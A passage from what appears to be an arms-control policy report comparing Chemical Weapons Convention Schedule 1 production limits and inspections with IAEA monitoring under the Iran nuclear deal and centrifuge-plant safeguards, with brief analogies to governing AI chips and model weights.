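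The rule against continuous operation is essential because a limit on vessel volume alone would still allow a large output. In a continuous process, ingredients keep flowing in and product keeps flowing out, so output depends on how long the material has to stay in the vessel. If it stays for one hour, a 100-litre vessel handles 2,400 litres a day, as much as 24 vessels of the same size that workers fill once a day.

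Vessel volume is also a steadier measure of capacity than the number of centrifuges, because a centrifuge's output depends on its model. Each litre of vessel holds at most about a litre of product, or roughly a kilogram for a typical liquid. Better chemistry could raise the yield in the example perhaps tenfold, but after that the operator could increase output only by running more batches.

Oddly, vessels of 5 litres or less do not count towards the 500-litre limit, and Part VI does not limit their number. On paper, a plant at the limit could double its volume by adding 100 five-litre flasks. Cheating this way would be laborious, and either the flasks would appear in the equipment inventory that the government has to send to the OPCW, or inspectors would find that they were missing from it.

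### The other sites a country may have

Paragraphs 10 to 12 of Part VI, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allow production at three other kinds of site.

| Site | Number per country | Permitted purposes | Limit on output | Declared and inspected? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single small-scale facility | One | Research, medical, pharmaceutical, protective | The national tonne | Yes |
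| Protective facility | One | Protective | 10 kg a year | Yes |
| Research, medical or pharmaceutical site | No limit | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | 10 kg a year each | Yes |
| Small laboratory | No limit | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Under 100 g a year each | No |

The treaty limits vessels only at the single small-scale facility. At the other facilities it limits output, so a drug company can make its 10 kg in whatever equipment it already owns. Output limits are harder to inspect, because an inspector can measure a vessel once but has to keep checking a production figure.

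Part VI is strictest about protective work, which most resembles a weapons programme. A country may make Schedule 1 chemicals for this purpose at no more than two sites, both of which must be open to inspectors. The exemption for small laboratories does not apply, so even a gram of nerve agent for a protective experiment has to come from one of these sites. The common summary that a country may have only one plant is therefore nearly right for military laboratories, though it is wrong for civilian ones.

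Because of the small-laboratory exemption, the OPCW does not have to visit every university department that makes a few milligrams of a toxin. Their output still counts towards the national one-tonne limit, though it would take more than 10,000 such laboratories to reach it. National law has to cover the exempt laboratories. Britain has declared only one Schedule 1 facility, at Porton Down, so the two civilian producers that it licensed in 2025 were probably working below 100 g. Scher and colleagues propose a similar exemption for small clusters of AI chips.

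Adding chemicals to Schedule 1 does not require a new set of rules. Member states added the Novichok nerve agents and other chemicals in 2019 without changing the size of the permitted plant, and the OPCW (2020) told governments to apply the existing declaration rules in Part VI.

### Declarations

A government must describe a Schedule 1 facility before it opens and then report on it twice a year. These reports do not have to cover the small exempt laboratories.

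| Deadline | What the government sends |
| --- | --- |
| 180 days before a new facility starts work | Its location and a detailed technical description |
| 180 days before a planned change to the facility | Notice of the change |
| 90 days before the start of each year | A forecast of which chemicals it will make, how much and why |
| 90 days after the end of each year | An account of what it made, used, received, shipped and stored |

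The description of the single small-scale facility must include an equipment inventory and detailed diagrams. An operator who wanted to install larger vessels or connect a continuous production line would have to announce the change six months ahead, or the plant would no longer match its diagrams.

Inspectors can use the annual account to calculate how much of a chemical should be in store. A plant that begins the year with 2 kg, makes 5 kg, receives 1 kg, uses 4 kg and ships 0.5 kg should end the year with 3.5 kg. If the store holds less, some is missing. The government must also report the names and quantities of the listed precursors used in production, so inspectors have a second way to estimate how much was made. It must also report the largest amount in store at any point in the year, because the stock could have been much higher in July than at year-end.

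Most governments meet the deadlines. For the 2026 forecasts, 21 of the 24 states with Schedule 1 facilities did so, according to the OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production* (2025). Belgium, Finland and Serbia were late but had all sent theirs by 5 November 2025. Governments are late more often with the annual accounts, which cover all three schedules and other chemical plants. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) records that 101 states submitted accounts for 2024, 25 of them after the deadline.

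The 24 states with Schedule 1 facilities include the United States, China, India, Pakistan and Iran, along with small countries such as Slovakia and Singapore. Russia, which once declared a stockpile of chemical weapons, is not among them.

### Inspections

Before a new facility opens, its government must sign an agreement with the OPCW on how the facility will be inspected. These agreements follow a standard model, so the two sides do not have to draft each one from scratch. The first inspection checks the plant against its declared description.

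After that, Part VI provides for "systematic verification" through inspections and monitoring instruments on the site. The frequency and length of inspections depend on the chemicals, the plant and the work done there, and Part VI sets no fixed number of visits.

Inspectors' checks depend on the type of site. At the single small-scale facility, they check that the government has declared the quantities correctly and has not exceeded one tonne. At the other declared sites, they also check that the plant makes no undeclared Schedule 1 chemical, that the quantities fit the stated purpose and that nobody has diverted the product. The longer list makes sense for these smaller producers because their sites have no limits on equipment, and a pharmaceutical plant may have large vessels that it uses for other products most of the year.

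At the end of 2024 there were 28 Schedule 1 facilities in 24 states, so at least 20 of those states had only one. The 11 inspections that year took an average of 21 inspector days each, or about a working week for a team of four.

OPCW inspectors made 23 Schedule 1 inspections in Britain between 1997 and 2025. Since 2013 they have come once every odd-numbered year, and the 2025 visit was to the single small-scale facility at Porton Down. An operator could easily plan around such a regular pattern and make a tonne in the two years between visits, if the yields in the earlier example are realistic, but would then have to falsify the records and hide the product. Monitoring instruments and less predictable timing would each make this harder.

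These checks apply only to facilities that governments have declared. The treaty allows challenge inspections of suspected hidden sites, but no state has ever requested one.

### Transfers between countries

If countries could trade Schedule 1 chemicals freely, a country with a bad record could get them from one with a good record. Part VI allows transfers only between member states and only for the four permitted purposes. The recipient may not pass the chemical on to a third country. Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before a transfer and include it in their annual declarations, so the OPCW should have four records of each transfer.

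The waiting period proved impractical for saxitoxin, a shellfish toxin that laboratories need in tiny amounts for diagnostic tests. Member states therefore added a paragraph that lets governments give notice as late as the time of transfer for medical or diagnostic shipments of 5 milligrams or less. The waiting period still applies to any transfer that could matter militarily. The change took effect on 31 October 1999, according to the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

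Transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals are few enough for someone to check every one. Seventeen states declared 29 transfers for 2023. In 28 of them, the sender and the recipient had each notified and declared the transfer. In the other, only the recipient had.

### Why states accepted a small plant instead of a ban

A complete ban would have been simpler to enforce in one respect, because any sarin that inspectors found would have been a violation. Under the actual rule, inspectors who find a flask of sarin have to check where it came from and what it is for before they can tell whether it is a violation.

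But a ban would have ended the medical and research uses and stopped members from testing their defences while other countries might still have the weapons. The concern about other countries remains, since Israel has signed the treaty but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025).

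Putting nearly all protective work in one declared place made the inspectors' job manageable. Large-scale production anywhere else became a violation, whatever its stated purpose. If the treaty had allowed protective work anywhere, inspectors would have had to judge the intentions of every military laboratory that handled nerve agents.

Records of the Geneva talks suggest that negotiators disagreed less about the single plant than about what to allow outside it. After the negotiating committee set up three working groups in 1988, one of them took up Schedule 1 chemicals "outside the single small-scale production facility" as a separate issue. The final treaty resolved that issue with exceptions for drug makers and laboratories. Governments also tried out the inspections before committing to the treaty. The Conference on Disarmament, the forum that negotiated the treaty, lists a Canadian report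 from April 1990 on a trial inspection at a single small-scale facility.

The treaty requires members to destroy or convert every chemical weapons production facility, and by 2025 they had destroyed 74 and converted 23. The drafters exempted the single small-scale facility from this requirement by excluding it from the definition of these facilities in Article II. Without the exclusion, a plant that could make more than a tonne of sarin a year would have counted as a weapons production facility even if it made only a few grams for antidote research.

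Few people wanted to make Schedule 1 chemicals for purposes other than weapons, so no large industry had to close or move its plants under the rule.

### Lighter rules for Schedules 2 and 3

The one-plant rule would have been impossible for chemicals that industry uses in bulk. In 2023, 124 states took part in transfers of about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals. Confining phosgene, which is one of them, to one small plant per country would have shut down much of the plastics industry. AI chips are closer to phosgene than to sarin because industry uses them in bulk, and this is the main difficulty in applying the rule to them.

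For Schedules 2 and 3, the treaty therefore does not limit quantity, the number of plants or vessel size. It relies on reporting and inspection above certain thresholds. A plant that makes or uses a Schedule 2 precursor must report once it handles more than a tonne a year, and it is open to routine inspection above 10 tonnes. A plant that makes Schedule 3 chemicals must report above 30 tonnes a year and is open to routine inspection above 200 tonnes, which is 200 times the entire national ceiling for Schedule 1.

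A fourth group, which the OPCW calls other chemical production facilities, covers plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of an organic chemical on none of the lists, or more than 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. The treaty includes them because some have equipment that could make weapons.

The OPCW's figures for 2024 show that each site gets less attention as the number of sites rises. The intervals in the table assume that inspections continue at the 2024 rate.

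| Type of site | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Average interval between visits | Inspector days per visit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 years | 10 |
| Other chemical plants | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years | 8 |

The interval for Schedule 3 is somewhat overstated, because inspectors also visit some of those sites for other chemicals made there. Even so, a manager at a typical Schedule 3 plant could work a whole career without meeting an OPCW inspector. The other chemical plants took up just over half of the inspector days spent on industry, but 97 percent of them had no visit that year.

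Trade controls weaken in the same order. Members may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside the treaty, but they may export Schedule 3 chemicals to them. Seven states reported such exports for 2023.

The records are also much less reliable than those for Schedule 1. Of the 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals large enough to require a declaration, 567 (70 percent) showed discrepancies. A discrepancy is not evidence of diversion, and with this much trade many are probably mistakes. But with so many discrepancies, a real diversion would be easy to miss.

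The inspections mostly find problems with paperwork. In 2024 the OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections, and after 108 of them it recommended that the government add information to its declarations. Eleven inspections raised issues that needed further attention. Inspectors took samples for chemical analysis on only six visits that year, and they took none in 2021 or 2022.

The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019 and about 80 a year during the pandemic. It has budgeted for 210 in 2026 and 241 in 2027 (OPCW, 2025). With 241 inspections, it could visit every Schedule 1 facility once a year and still have more than 200 left for about 5,000 other sites.

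## Monitoring machines, surplus equipment and parts

OPCW inspectors visit the average Schedule 1 plant once every two and a half years. Iran could have broken the JCPOA's limits much faster than that, so the IAEA combined frequent visits with equipment that kept working between them. Yukiya Amano, then the agency's head, said in an IAEA statement that it installs seals and cameras to know "what is happening when our inspectors are not physically present".

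The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) is Iran's deal with the E3/EU+3, meaning the six powers and the EU. In it, Iran agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency use electronic seals, automatic enrichment measurement and other modern instruments for at least 15 years. Iran also had to provide office space at its nuclear sites, where the instruments would send their readings.

### Seals and cameras

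A seal on a door, valve or container shows whether anyone has opened it. The simplest kind is a numbered metal cap on a wire, which an inspector has to collect and examine. An electronic seal typically sends light through a loop of optical fibre and records the time if anyone opens or cuts the loop. In Iran the electronic seals reported their status to inspectors elsewhere on the site, so the inspectors could learn of a break without visiting each seal. According to the IAEA, it had put some 2,000 tamper-proof seals on nuclear material and equipment in Iran by 2018.

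A broken seal shows that someone opened the container but not what they did next, and an intact seal gives little assurance if the operator can reach the contents another way, such as through the back wall of a storeroom. The IAEA therefore also uses cameras.

The cameras in Iran took hundreds of thousands of images a day, about half of all the images the agency collected worldwide. Even 200,000 a day is more than two a second, so software has to pick out the frames where something changed. A camera can show workers carrying a centrifuge out of a room, but not what is inside a closed crate or how far a cascade is enriching uranium.

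Cameras are also easy to break. In June 2021, apparent sabotage at a centrifuge parts workshop in Karaj destroyed one of the agency's four cameras there, and Iran did not return the camera's storage medium (Euronews, 2021). The damage was obvious, but the footage was still missing.

### Measuring enrichment

A cascade looks the same from outside whether it is enriching uranium to 3.67 percent or 20 percent. Inspectors used to check the level by shipping samples to the IAEA's laboratories in Austria, which could take three weeks or longer. In January 2016 the agency installed a new online enrichment monitor at Natanz that continuously measures the enrichment of the gas flowing through the pipes.

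The monitor uses a sodium iodide crystal to detect gamma rays from uranium-235, which gives the amount of that isotope in the pipe. Pressure and temperature sensors give the total amount of gas. Dividing the first amount by the second gives the enrichment level.

Take a litre of uranium hexafluoride at 300 kelvin (27°C) and 5,000 pascals, about a twentieth of atmospheric pressure. These conditions are only an illustration. By the ideal gas law, the number of moles is

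n = PV/RT = (5,000 × 0.001)/(8.314 × 300) = 0.0020.

Each mole contains about 238 grams of uranium, so the litre holds 477 milligrams. If the gamma detector measures 17.5 milligrams of uranium-235, the enrichment is 17.5/477, or 3.67 percent. A reading of 95 milligrams would mean 20 percent.

Without the pressure sensor, an operator could make the monitor understate enrichment by lowering the gas pressure. Gas enriched to 20 percent at 920 pascals gives off as many gamma rays per litre as gas enriched to 3.67 percent at 5,000 pascals. Sensor errors also directly affect the result. If the pressure reading is 5 percent too high, gas enriched to 3.67 percent appears to be enriched to 3.5 percent. The agency still sent some samples to its laboratories, which are slower but more precise.

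To prevent tampering, the IAEA put the components in sealed boxes joined by special tubing and coated them with a paint that shows interference. The monitor encrypts its data and can run on batteries, so cutting the power would not immediately stop it.

The monitor's speed advantage over a laboratory matters more or less depending on the uranium a country already has. Under the JCPOA's twelve-month breakout time, a three-week wait for a laboratory result would have used up only a small part of the warning time. With 300 kg of gas enriched to 20 percent, breakout would take 18 days, so the bomb material could have been ready before the laboratory result. The monitor can also check other declared enrichment levels. In 2023 the agency installed real-time enrichment monitoring on the centrifuge lines at Natanz and Fordow that were enriching to 60 percent, according to a diplomat quoted by VOA.

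The monitor measures only the pipes it is attached to. To look for enrichment elsewhere in a building, inspectors swab surfaces and send the swabs to a laboratory. Enrichment plants release tiny amounts of uranium that settle as dust, and technicians can measure the isotopes in individual particles. Removing every particle from a building is very difficult. By November 2017, inspectors had taken hundreds of environmental samples in Iran, according to the IAEA.

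Swab sampling is slow, and its results can be ambiguous because a particle may have arrived on second-hand equipment. Inspectors also have to get into the building to take the samples.

### Keeping the surplus centrifuges

The deal let Iran store the more than 13,000 centrifuges it removed rather than scrap them. Iran moved them to Hall B of the main plant at Natanz, along with pipes, valves, pressure gauges and the frequency inverters that control rotor speed. On Implementation Day the IAEA (2016) confirmed that Iran had also moved the surplus from its pilot plant to Hall B. Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* lists about 10,000 IR-1s and 1,000 IR-2ms in storage, which seems to leave out the machines from Fordow.

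In 2015 the Bipartisan Policy Center asked whether the surplus machines would stay in Iran and whether Iran would dismantle them. Annex I later specified where the machines would be kept but did not require Iran to dismantle them.

Iran could take an IR-1 out of storage only to replace one that had failed, and the IAEA had to confirm the failure before anyone removed the broken machine. The swap was one for one, so the number in use could not rise. The agency recorded 20 withdrawals for Natanz in its February 2018 report, 34 in its August 2018 report and none in its early 2019 report. Iran could build new IR-1s only if the store fell to 500. At 34 withdrawals a quarter, 10,000 spares would last more than 70 years.

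This arrangement also made the inspectors' work easier. If Iran had destroyed its spares, it would have needed to keep making IR-1s to replace the ones that broke down, and a working factory is harder to monitor than a closed hall.

The drawback was that Iran could put the machines back. At 0.85 SWU a year for each IR-1 and 3.7 for each IR-2m, the stored machines had a capacity of about 12,200 SWU a year, nearly three times that of the plant Iran was running. How dangerous this was depended on how fast Iran could reinstall them. The permitted plant produced 358 SWU a month. If Iran added r SWU of monthly capacity every month, the total work after t months would be

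W = 358t + ½rt²,

and a bomb's worth of material takes 4,415 SWU from the permitted stock. Between 2007 and 2012, Iran brought about 130 IR-1s a month into operation at Natanz. At that pace r is about 9, and the breakout time falls only from twelve months to eleven. If Iran could reinstall 1,000 a month, r would be 71 and the breakout time about seven months.

Negotiators demanded that Iran make other equipment unusable. Iran had to remove the calandria, the vessel that holds the core, from its unfinished heavy-water reactor at Arak and fill the calandria's openings with concrete. One cascade at the pilot plant stayed in place, but Iran took out the rotors and injected epoxy resin into the pipes.

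The stored centrifuges needed 15 years of monitoring, whereas concrete needs little checking once it has set. The monitoring also depended on Iran's permission, which Iran later withdrew (IAEA, 2025).

But Iran would probably never have agreed to scrap two-thirds of its centrifuges. It had refused even to close a site. Iran was to get a modern reactor at Arak, built with foreign help, to replace the old design, but nobody offered it better centrifuges. The sanctions relief could also be reversed, and storing the centrifuges meant Iran could reinstall them if the United States reimposed sanctions.

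Destroying the surplus centrifuges instead of storing them would have given other governments much more time. At a replacement rate of 130 a month, Iran would have needed more than six years to replace 10,000 IR-1s. Destruction is clearly safer if a country will accept it, but without storage there would probably have been no deal with Iran.

### Rotors and uranium ore

Monitoring at Natanz would not reveal a plant that Iran had never declared. To make that kind of cheating harder, the negotiators also had the IAEA monitor what such a plant would need.

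A secret plant starting from natural uranium would need 5,360 SWU and about 6 tonnes of uranium for one bomb. It would need about 6,300 IR-1 centrifuges or 1,030 IR-6 centrifuges to finish in a year.

A centrifuge's rotor consists of thin tubes. In some models, flexible rings called bellows join the tubes and help a long rotor survive the vibrations as it speeds up. For 20 years, Iran had to report all its rotor tubes and bellows, including those inside finished centrifuges, and let inspectors count and number them. This monitoring was due to continue for five years after the checks on stored machines ended.

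Iran also had to declare the equipment that made these parts. Flow-forming machines press metal into thin tubes, while filament-winding machines wrap fibre around a core called a mandrel. The IAEA could monitor both types of machine continuously to check that Iran was making rotors only for permitted centrifuges.

In January 2016 the deal's Joint Commission extended the controls to raw materials. Iran had to take materials such as carbon fibre for its rotor tubes from a designated store under IAEA monitoring. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank critical of the deal, reported that by November 2019 Iran was using carbon fibre from outside that system (FDD 2019).

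The main gap was in the first inventory, which Iran supplied. Inspectors could check that the listed parts existed but not that the list was complete, so any rotors Iran had hidden before 2016 would never have entered the records. Better machines also make a small hidden stock more dangerous. If the IR-8 performs as estimated, about 410 of them could do the work of 1,030 IR-6s.

For 25 years, the IAEA was to monitor the uranium itself, from the point where a mill turns ore into a concentrate called yellowcake. Iran had to send all the yellowcake it produced or imported to a declared conversion plant, such as the one at Isfahan, which turns it into compounds including the gas that centrifuges use.

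Six tonnes of uranium makes about 7 tonnes of yellowcake, or roughly 18 standard drums. A mill could lose that much without anyone noticing if inspectors checked only the drums in its warehouse. Iran therefore had to give the IAEA enough information to verify production as well as stocks.

### The procurement channel

Iran bought some of its equipment abroad, so the deal also set up a procurement channel for nuclear goods and dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, published a guide to the channel for exporters.

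A government whose company wanted to sell such goods to Iran had to send the UN Security Council a proposal that named the buyer and the intended use and included a certificate signed by an Iranian authority. A working group of the deal's parties, including Iran, had up to 30 working days to decide. If nobody objected by then, the group recommended approval. After an objection, two members could refer the case to the Joint Commission, which also had to agree unanimously, so a single government could block a sale.

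Albright and Stricker (2017) explained in *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel* that an effective channel would give confidence that Iran was not buying goods for a secret centrifuge plant. The channel would also make it harder for Iran to stockpile equipment for a rapid expansion if the deal collapsed. By mid-June 2017, exporters had proposed 16 sales, including machine tools, carbon fibre and frequency changers, which can control the speed of factory motors or centrifuges. Six of the sales were for Iran's car industry. Albright and Stricker wanted rigorous checks because Iran and other countries had used car, oil and dental companies as fronts for military purchases.

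They doubted that governments were making those checks. Officials told them that each reviewing agency typically had one to five days to consider a proposal. Only the exporting country had the right to check what happened to dual-use goods in Iran, and nobody had reported doing so. Russia and China had also obtained exemptions for their work at Fordow and Arak, so they only had to notify the Security Council of transfers there.

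The channel was still useful because it made any unapproved purchase of listed goods a violation, whatever the buyer wanted them for. An intelligence agency that found an unapproved shipment of frequency changers would not need to prove that they were going to a secret plant.

The channel also covered uranium. Kazakhstan considered selling Iran 950 tonnes of natural uranium, enough for more than 150 bombs at 6 tonnes of feed each. According to Albright and Stricker's sources, the other powers advised Kazakhstan not to apply because they would not approve the sale.

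Few exporters used the channel. By December 2024 they had made 52 proposals, of which 37 were approved, 5 were not approved and 10 were withdrawn (Frazier, *Eighteenth six-month report of the Facilitator*, 2024). Decisions took 50 days on average. By May 2025 the working group had met 99 times, almost twice per proposal (United Nations, *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council*, 2025). US sanctions probably deterred many sellers after the United States left the deal and the working group in 2018. Iran may also have bought some goods illegally. Albright and Stricker cited German intelligence reports that it was still seeking missile equipment that way in 2016.

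### Why a secret plant needs secret suppliers

Under these rules, a secret enrichment plant would also have required uranium from outside the monitored mills, a hidden conversion plant, a hidden rotor workshop and hidden imports of anything Iran could not make. If each of these four had an independent 30 percent chance of discovery, the chance of all four staying hidden would be 0.7⁴, or 24 percent.

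That calculation probably overstates the system's effectiveness. A government that can hide one operation is likely to be good at hiding others, and it wouldn't need a workshop if a foreign supplier sold it finished rotors. Still, each extra operation involves more people and more purchases, any of which could reveal the project.

### Gaps in the record

Inspectors can return to a hall and count its centrifuges, but they cannot count rotors that left a workshop while nobody was watching. For small, movable items, the IAEA therefore relies on continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that starts with a verified inventory and adds every later change.

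If the record has a gap, the number of unknown items could be as high as the production rate multiplied by the length of the gap. Suppose Iran's workshops could make 100 IR-6 rotors a month. They might make about 90 unrecorded rotors in a four-week gap, less than a tenth of the number needed for the secret plant described above. In a year-long gap, they might make 1,200, enough for the whole plant.

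After Iran stopped applying the deal's monitoring rules in February 2021, the agency's cameras kept running, but their data stayed in Iran under seal. Inspectors serviced the equipment every three months. This preserved most of the record for later but gave no warning in the meantime, because the agency could not see the footage.

When Iran ordered the removal of the monitoring equipment, including 27 cameras, in June 2022, the IAEA wrote in *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) that it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the interruption lasted no more than three to four weeks. The interruption lasted far longer, and the IAEA (2025) has concluded that it cannot restore the record for centrifuges, rotors, bellows and ore concentrate. In November 2026, Iran was still keeping inspectors out of the nuclear sites bombed in June 2025, according to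 Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

### Effort and cost

In 2016 the IAEA was monitoring 18 nuclear facilities and 9 other locations in Iran (IAEA 2016). It had more than doubled the number of staff assigned to this work since before the 2013 interim agreement took effect. By 2018, its inspectors were spending 3,000 inspector days a year in the country, twice as many as in 2013, so about eight were there on an average day. In 2024 the OPCW spent only about 2,200 inspector days on industrial sites worldwide.

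Before monitoring under the JCPOA began, the IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2015) estimated that it would cost an extra €9.2 million a year. Of this, €3.0 million was for the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. The other €6.2 million was for checking the JCPOA's own limits, including €2.2 million for inspectors. The total was slightly less than the extra cost of monitoring the interim deal, which was €0.8 million a month, or €9.6 million a year. But the agency's regular budget for 2016 did not cover €5.2 million of the new costs, so the agency had to seek outside contributions.

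## Inspectors' access and the protection of secrets

Iran accepted cameras in its centrifuge halls, but commercial enrichment companies generally keep them out because a good picture of the equipment could help a competitor or a government that wants nuclear weapons. Companies worry about inspectors for the same reason, much as an AI developer would worry about a visitor copying its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Governments have therefore negotiated in detail how much warning a plant gets, what inspectors may see and whether anyone can turn them away.

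### The Hexapartite project

A former IAEA official recalls in PNNL's *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants* that inspectors once asked to enter the plant at Almelo in the Netherlands and the operator refused. From outside, they could not rule out that the plant was enriching uranium beyond the declared level. Walker (2017) writes in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* that such disputes delayed a standard inspection method for more than a decade.

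In November 1980 the six countries with centrifuge technology began the Hexapartite Safeguards Project to settle the matter. They were Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany, and they worked with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. The British, Dutch and West Germans were partners in an enrichment business but could not agree on a common position. By late 1981, according to Walker, the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors for Almelo.

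The negotiators were weighing what inspectors could learn against how much technology they would see. An American contribution, *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, 1981), studied this trade-off for a plant planned for Portsmouth, Ohio. Inspectors would learn most on the floor of the centrifuge hall, but they would also see the most technology there. The team looked for ways around this, including radiation monitors on the roof, instruments behind ports in the wall and measurements from an overhead crane. It considered 290 combinations of instrument, place and method, and narrowed them to ten strategies. It rejected having plant employees carry a camera for the inspectors, because the employees could easily misrepresent where they were filming.

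On 4 February 1983 the project settled on limited-frequency unannounced access, which lets inspectors make a few visits a year to the centrifuge hall at times the operator cannot predict. Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* presents it as the best solution for commercial plants in countries that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. All six countries were to accept the same approach, so no company would have to show inspectors more than its rivals did.

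### What inspectors look for in a centrifuge hall

Inspectors can check a centrifuge plant for cheating while most of its secrets stay hidden inside the machines, because the signs of cheating are mostly outside them. To make weapons-grade uranium in a plant designed to enrich uranium for reactor fuel, an operator would typically connect cascades in series or add equipment to feed and withdraw gas. An inspector can see new pipes and cylinders without seeing the rotors and bearings, which are inside a casing.

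*Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) describes a typical visit. The inspectors ask for entry within two hours of notifying the national authorities. They walk through the hall and compare the pipes with reference photographs from an earlier visit. Because the photographs are sensitive, they stay at the plant in an enclosure that the IAEA and the national authorities seal jointly. The inspectors can also swab surfaces for uranium dust and hold a detector against the pipes.

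The detector indicates only whether the gas is below 20 percent uranium-235, the boundary between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium. This is enough to detect production for a bomb but reveals little about how well the centrifuges perform. Operators seldom let inspectors take gas samples from the hall.

Good plant design makes it easier to give inspectors access while protecting secrets. Durst and colleagues recommend running the main pipes in plain view with colour-coded labels, covering instrument displays that would reveal operating conditions, and avoiding hidden basements next to the centrifuge hall. In modern plants, rail carts carry uranium cylinders along fixed routes, so inspectors can track them.

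Two hours gives staff time to cover a display but not to undo a week of plumbing. Whether inspectors arrive during the cheating at all depends on how often they come. If n visits a year fall at random and the misuse lasts D days, the chance of at least one visit in that time is

P = 1 − e^(−nD/365).

The IAEA typically makes 4 to 14 of these visits to an enrichment plant each year. If misuse lasts 30 days, the chance that at least one visit falls during it is 28 percent with 4 visits a year and 68 percent with 14. If it lasts 10 days, the chances fall to 10 and 32 percent. Some countries also exclude visits at night, on weekends and on holidays, although a rebuilt cascade would still be in place when inspectors were next allowed in.

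### Extra uranium and very large plants

An operator could also cheat without changing any pipes, by secretly enriching extra natural uranium to ordinary reactor grade and sending it to a hidden site for further enrichment. The hall would look normal and the gas would pass the 20 percent test. Boyer, Swinhoe and colleagues point out in *Defining the Needs for Non Destructive Assay* (2009) that the 1983 approach did not address this case, although the IAEA was still using the same basic approach in 2009.

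The IAEA responded by adding random inspections and an electronic "mailbox" in which the operator declares cylinder movements. An operator that has to file before knowing whether inspectors will come that day risks being caught if it leaves out a cylinder. The agency tested the system successfully at an enrichment plant in Gronau, Germany.

Modern plants are also much larger than those of 1983. *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) models a plant with eight units of ten cascades each and a total capacity of 4 million SWU a year, about 930 times that of the 5,060 IR-1s in the Iran deal. In the scenario, the operator rebuilds one unit so that nine cascades feed the tenth, while the other seven units keep making 5 percent fuel. With ten days of earlier production in storage, the plant could make enough weapons-grade uranium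 for 17 bombs in a month, not counting the time needed to change the pipes.

A dozen visits a year is too few for a plant like that. An operator could explain a stopped unit as maintenance, and sending inspectors every time a unit stopped would be expensive. Goldston and colleagues therefore want permanent instruments to detect possible changes to the pipes, so the IAEA can send inspectors when something looks wrong. They suggest remotely monitored seals on the ports an operator would use to reconnect cascades, and sensors for hydrogen fluoride, a gas that forms when uranium hexafluoride leaks into moist air.

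### Brazil's covered centrifuges

Brazil tested these arrangements in 2004 at its new enrichment plant in Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. The plant's centrifuges reportedly used two magnetic bearings instead of one, and the government considered the design a commercial secret. In April it kept IAEA inspectors from seeing many of the components. According to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test*, Brazil worried that two hours' notice would not give it enough time to cover the sensitive parts.

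*Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* (2004) warned that Brazil could configure the plant to fuel several nuclear weapons a year, and that the outcome would set a precedent for Iran. The IAEA wanted a better view to make sure nobody was diverting uranium.

In October Brazil offered to show the pipes and valves and keep the rest behind panels. According to the Arms Control Association, the head of its nuclear commission said the agency was no longer asking for "total and unrestricted access". Inspectors returned in November to check the plant's design, and late that year the two sides reportedly agreed that Brazil could cover the bearings in the first part of the plant.

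The compromise was reasonable because inspectors need to trace the pipes but do not need to see the centrifuges' bearings. It would have been a bad compromise if the panels had been large enough to hide an extra connection between cascades. The plant is still under inspection. In December 2025, ABACC, the joint Brazilian-Argentine nuclear inspectorate, trained six of its own inspectors and six from the IAEA there and in Rio de Janeiro.

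### Access under the Iran deal

The JCPOA gave inspectors far more access than they get at a commercial plant. It allowed the IAEA to visit the relevant buildings at Natanz and Fordow daily on request for 15 years. Cheating that lasted ten days would probably go undetected with 14 random visits a year, but not with daily visits.

The harder negotiations concerned places Iran had not declared. Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors already visiting a nuclear site can normally enter any other building there with two hours' notice, and the IAEA gives 24 hours' notice in other cases. But the Protocol has no timetable for settling a dispute if the host refuses. The JCPOA added one for 15 years:

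| Day | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The IAEA requests access to a suspicious place |
| 1 to 14 | Iran and the IAEA try to agree on access or another way to settle the concern |
| 15 to 21 | The Joint Commission consults and can decide what Iran must do |
| 22 to 24 | Iran carries out the decision |

Five of the Commission's eight members could decide on access. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU had five votes, so Iran, Russia and China could not block it together. After the United States left the deal in 2018, the remaining Western members had only four votes and could no longer approve it on their own. NIAC, an Iranian-American group, noted that Iran would be violating the deal if it refused access after a binding decision.

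The Israeli research institute INSS pointed out that only the IAEA could start the process. A government that suspected a hidden plant would first have to persuade the agency, which then had to explain its concern to Iran and ask for clarification. The 24 days began only when the agency later requested access, so Iran would have had additional warning before then.

### Whether 24 days is long enough to hide the evidence

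The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Delayed Inspections* contrasted the final text with the April 2015 outline, which had suggested that inspectors could go anywhere at any time. Critics worried that in 24 days a government could move equipment, clean the building and invent an innocent explanation.

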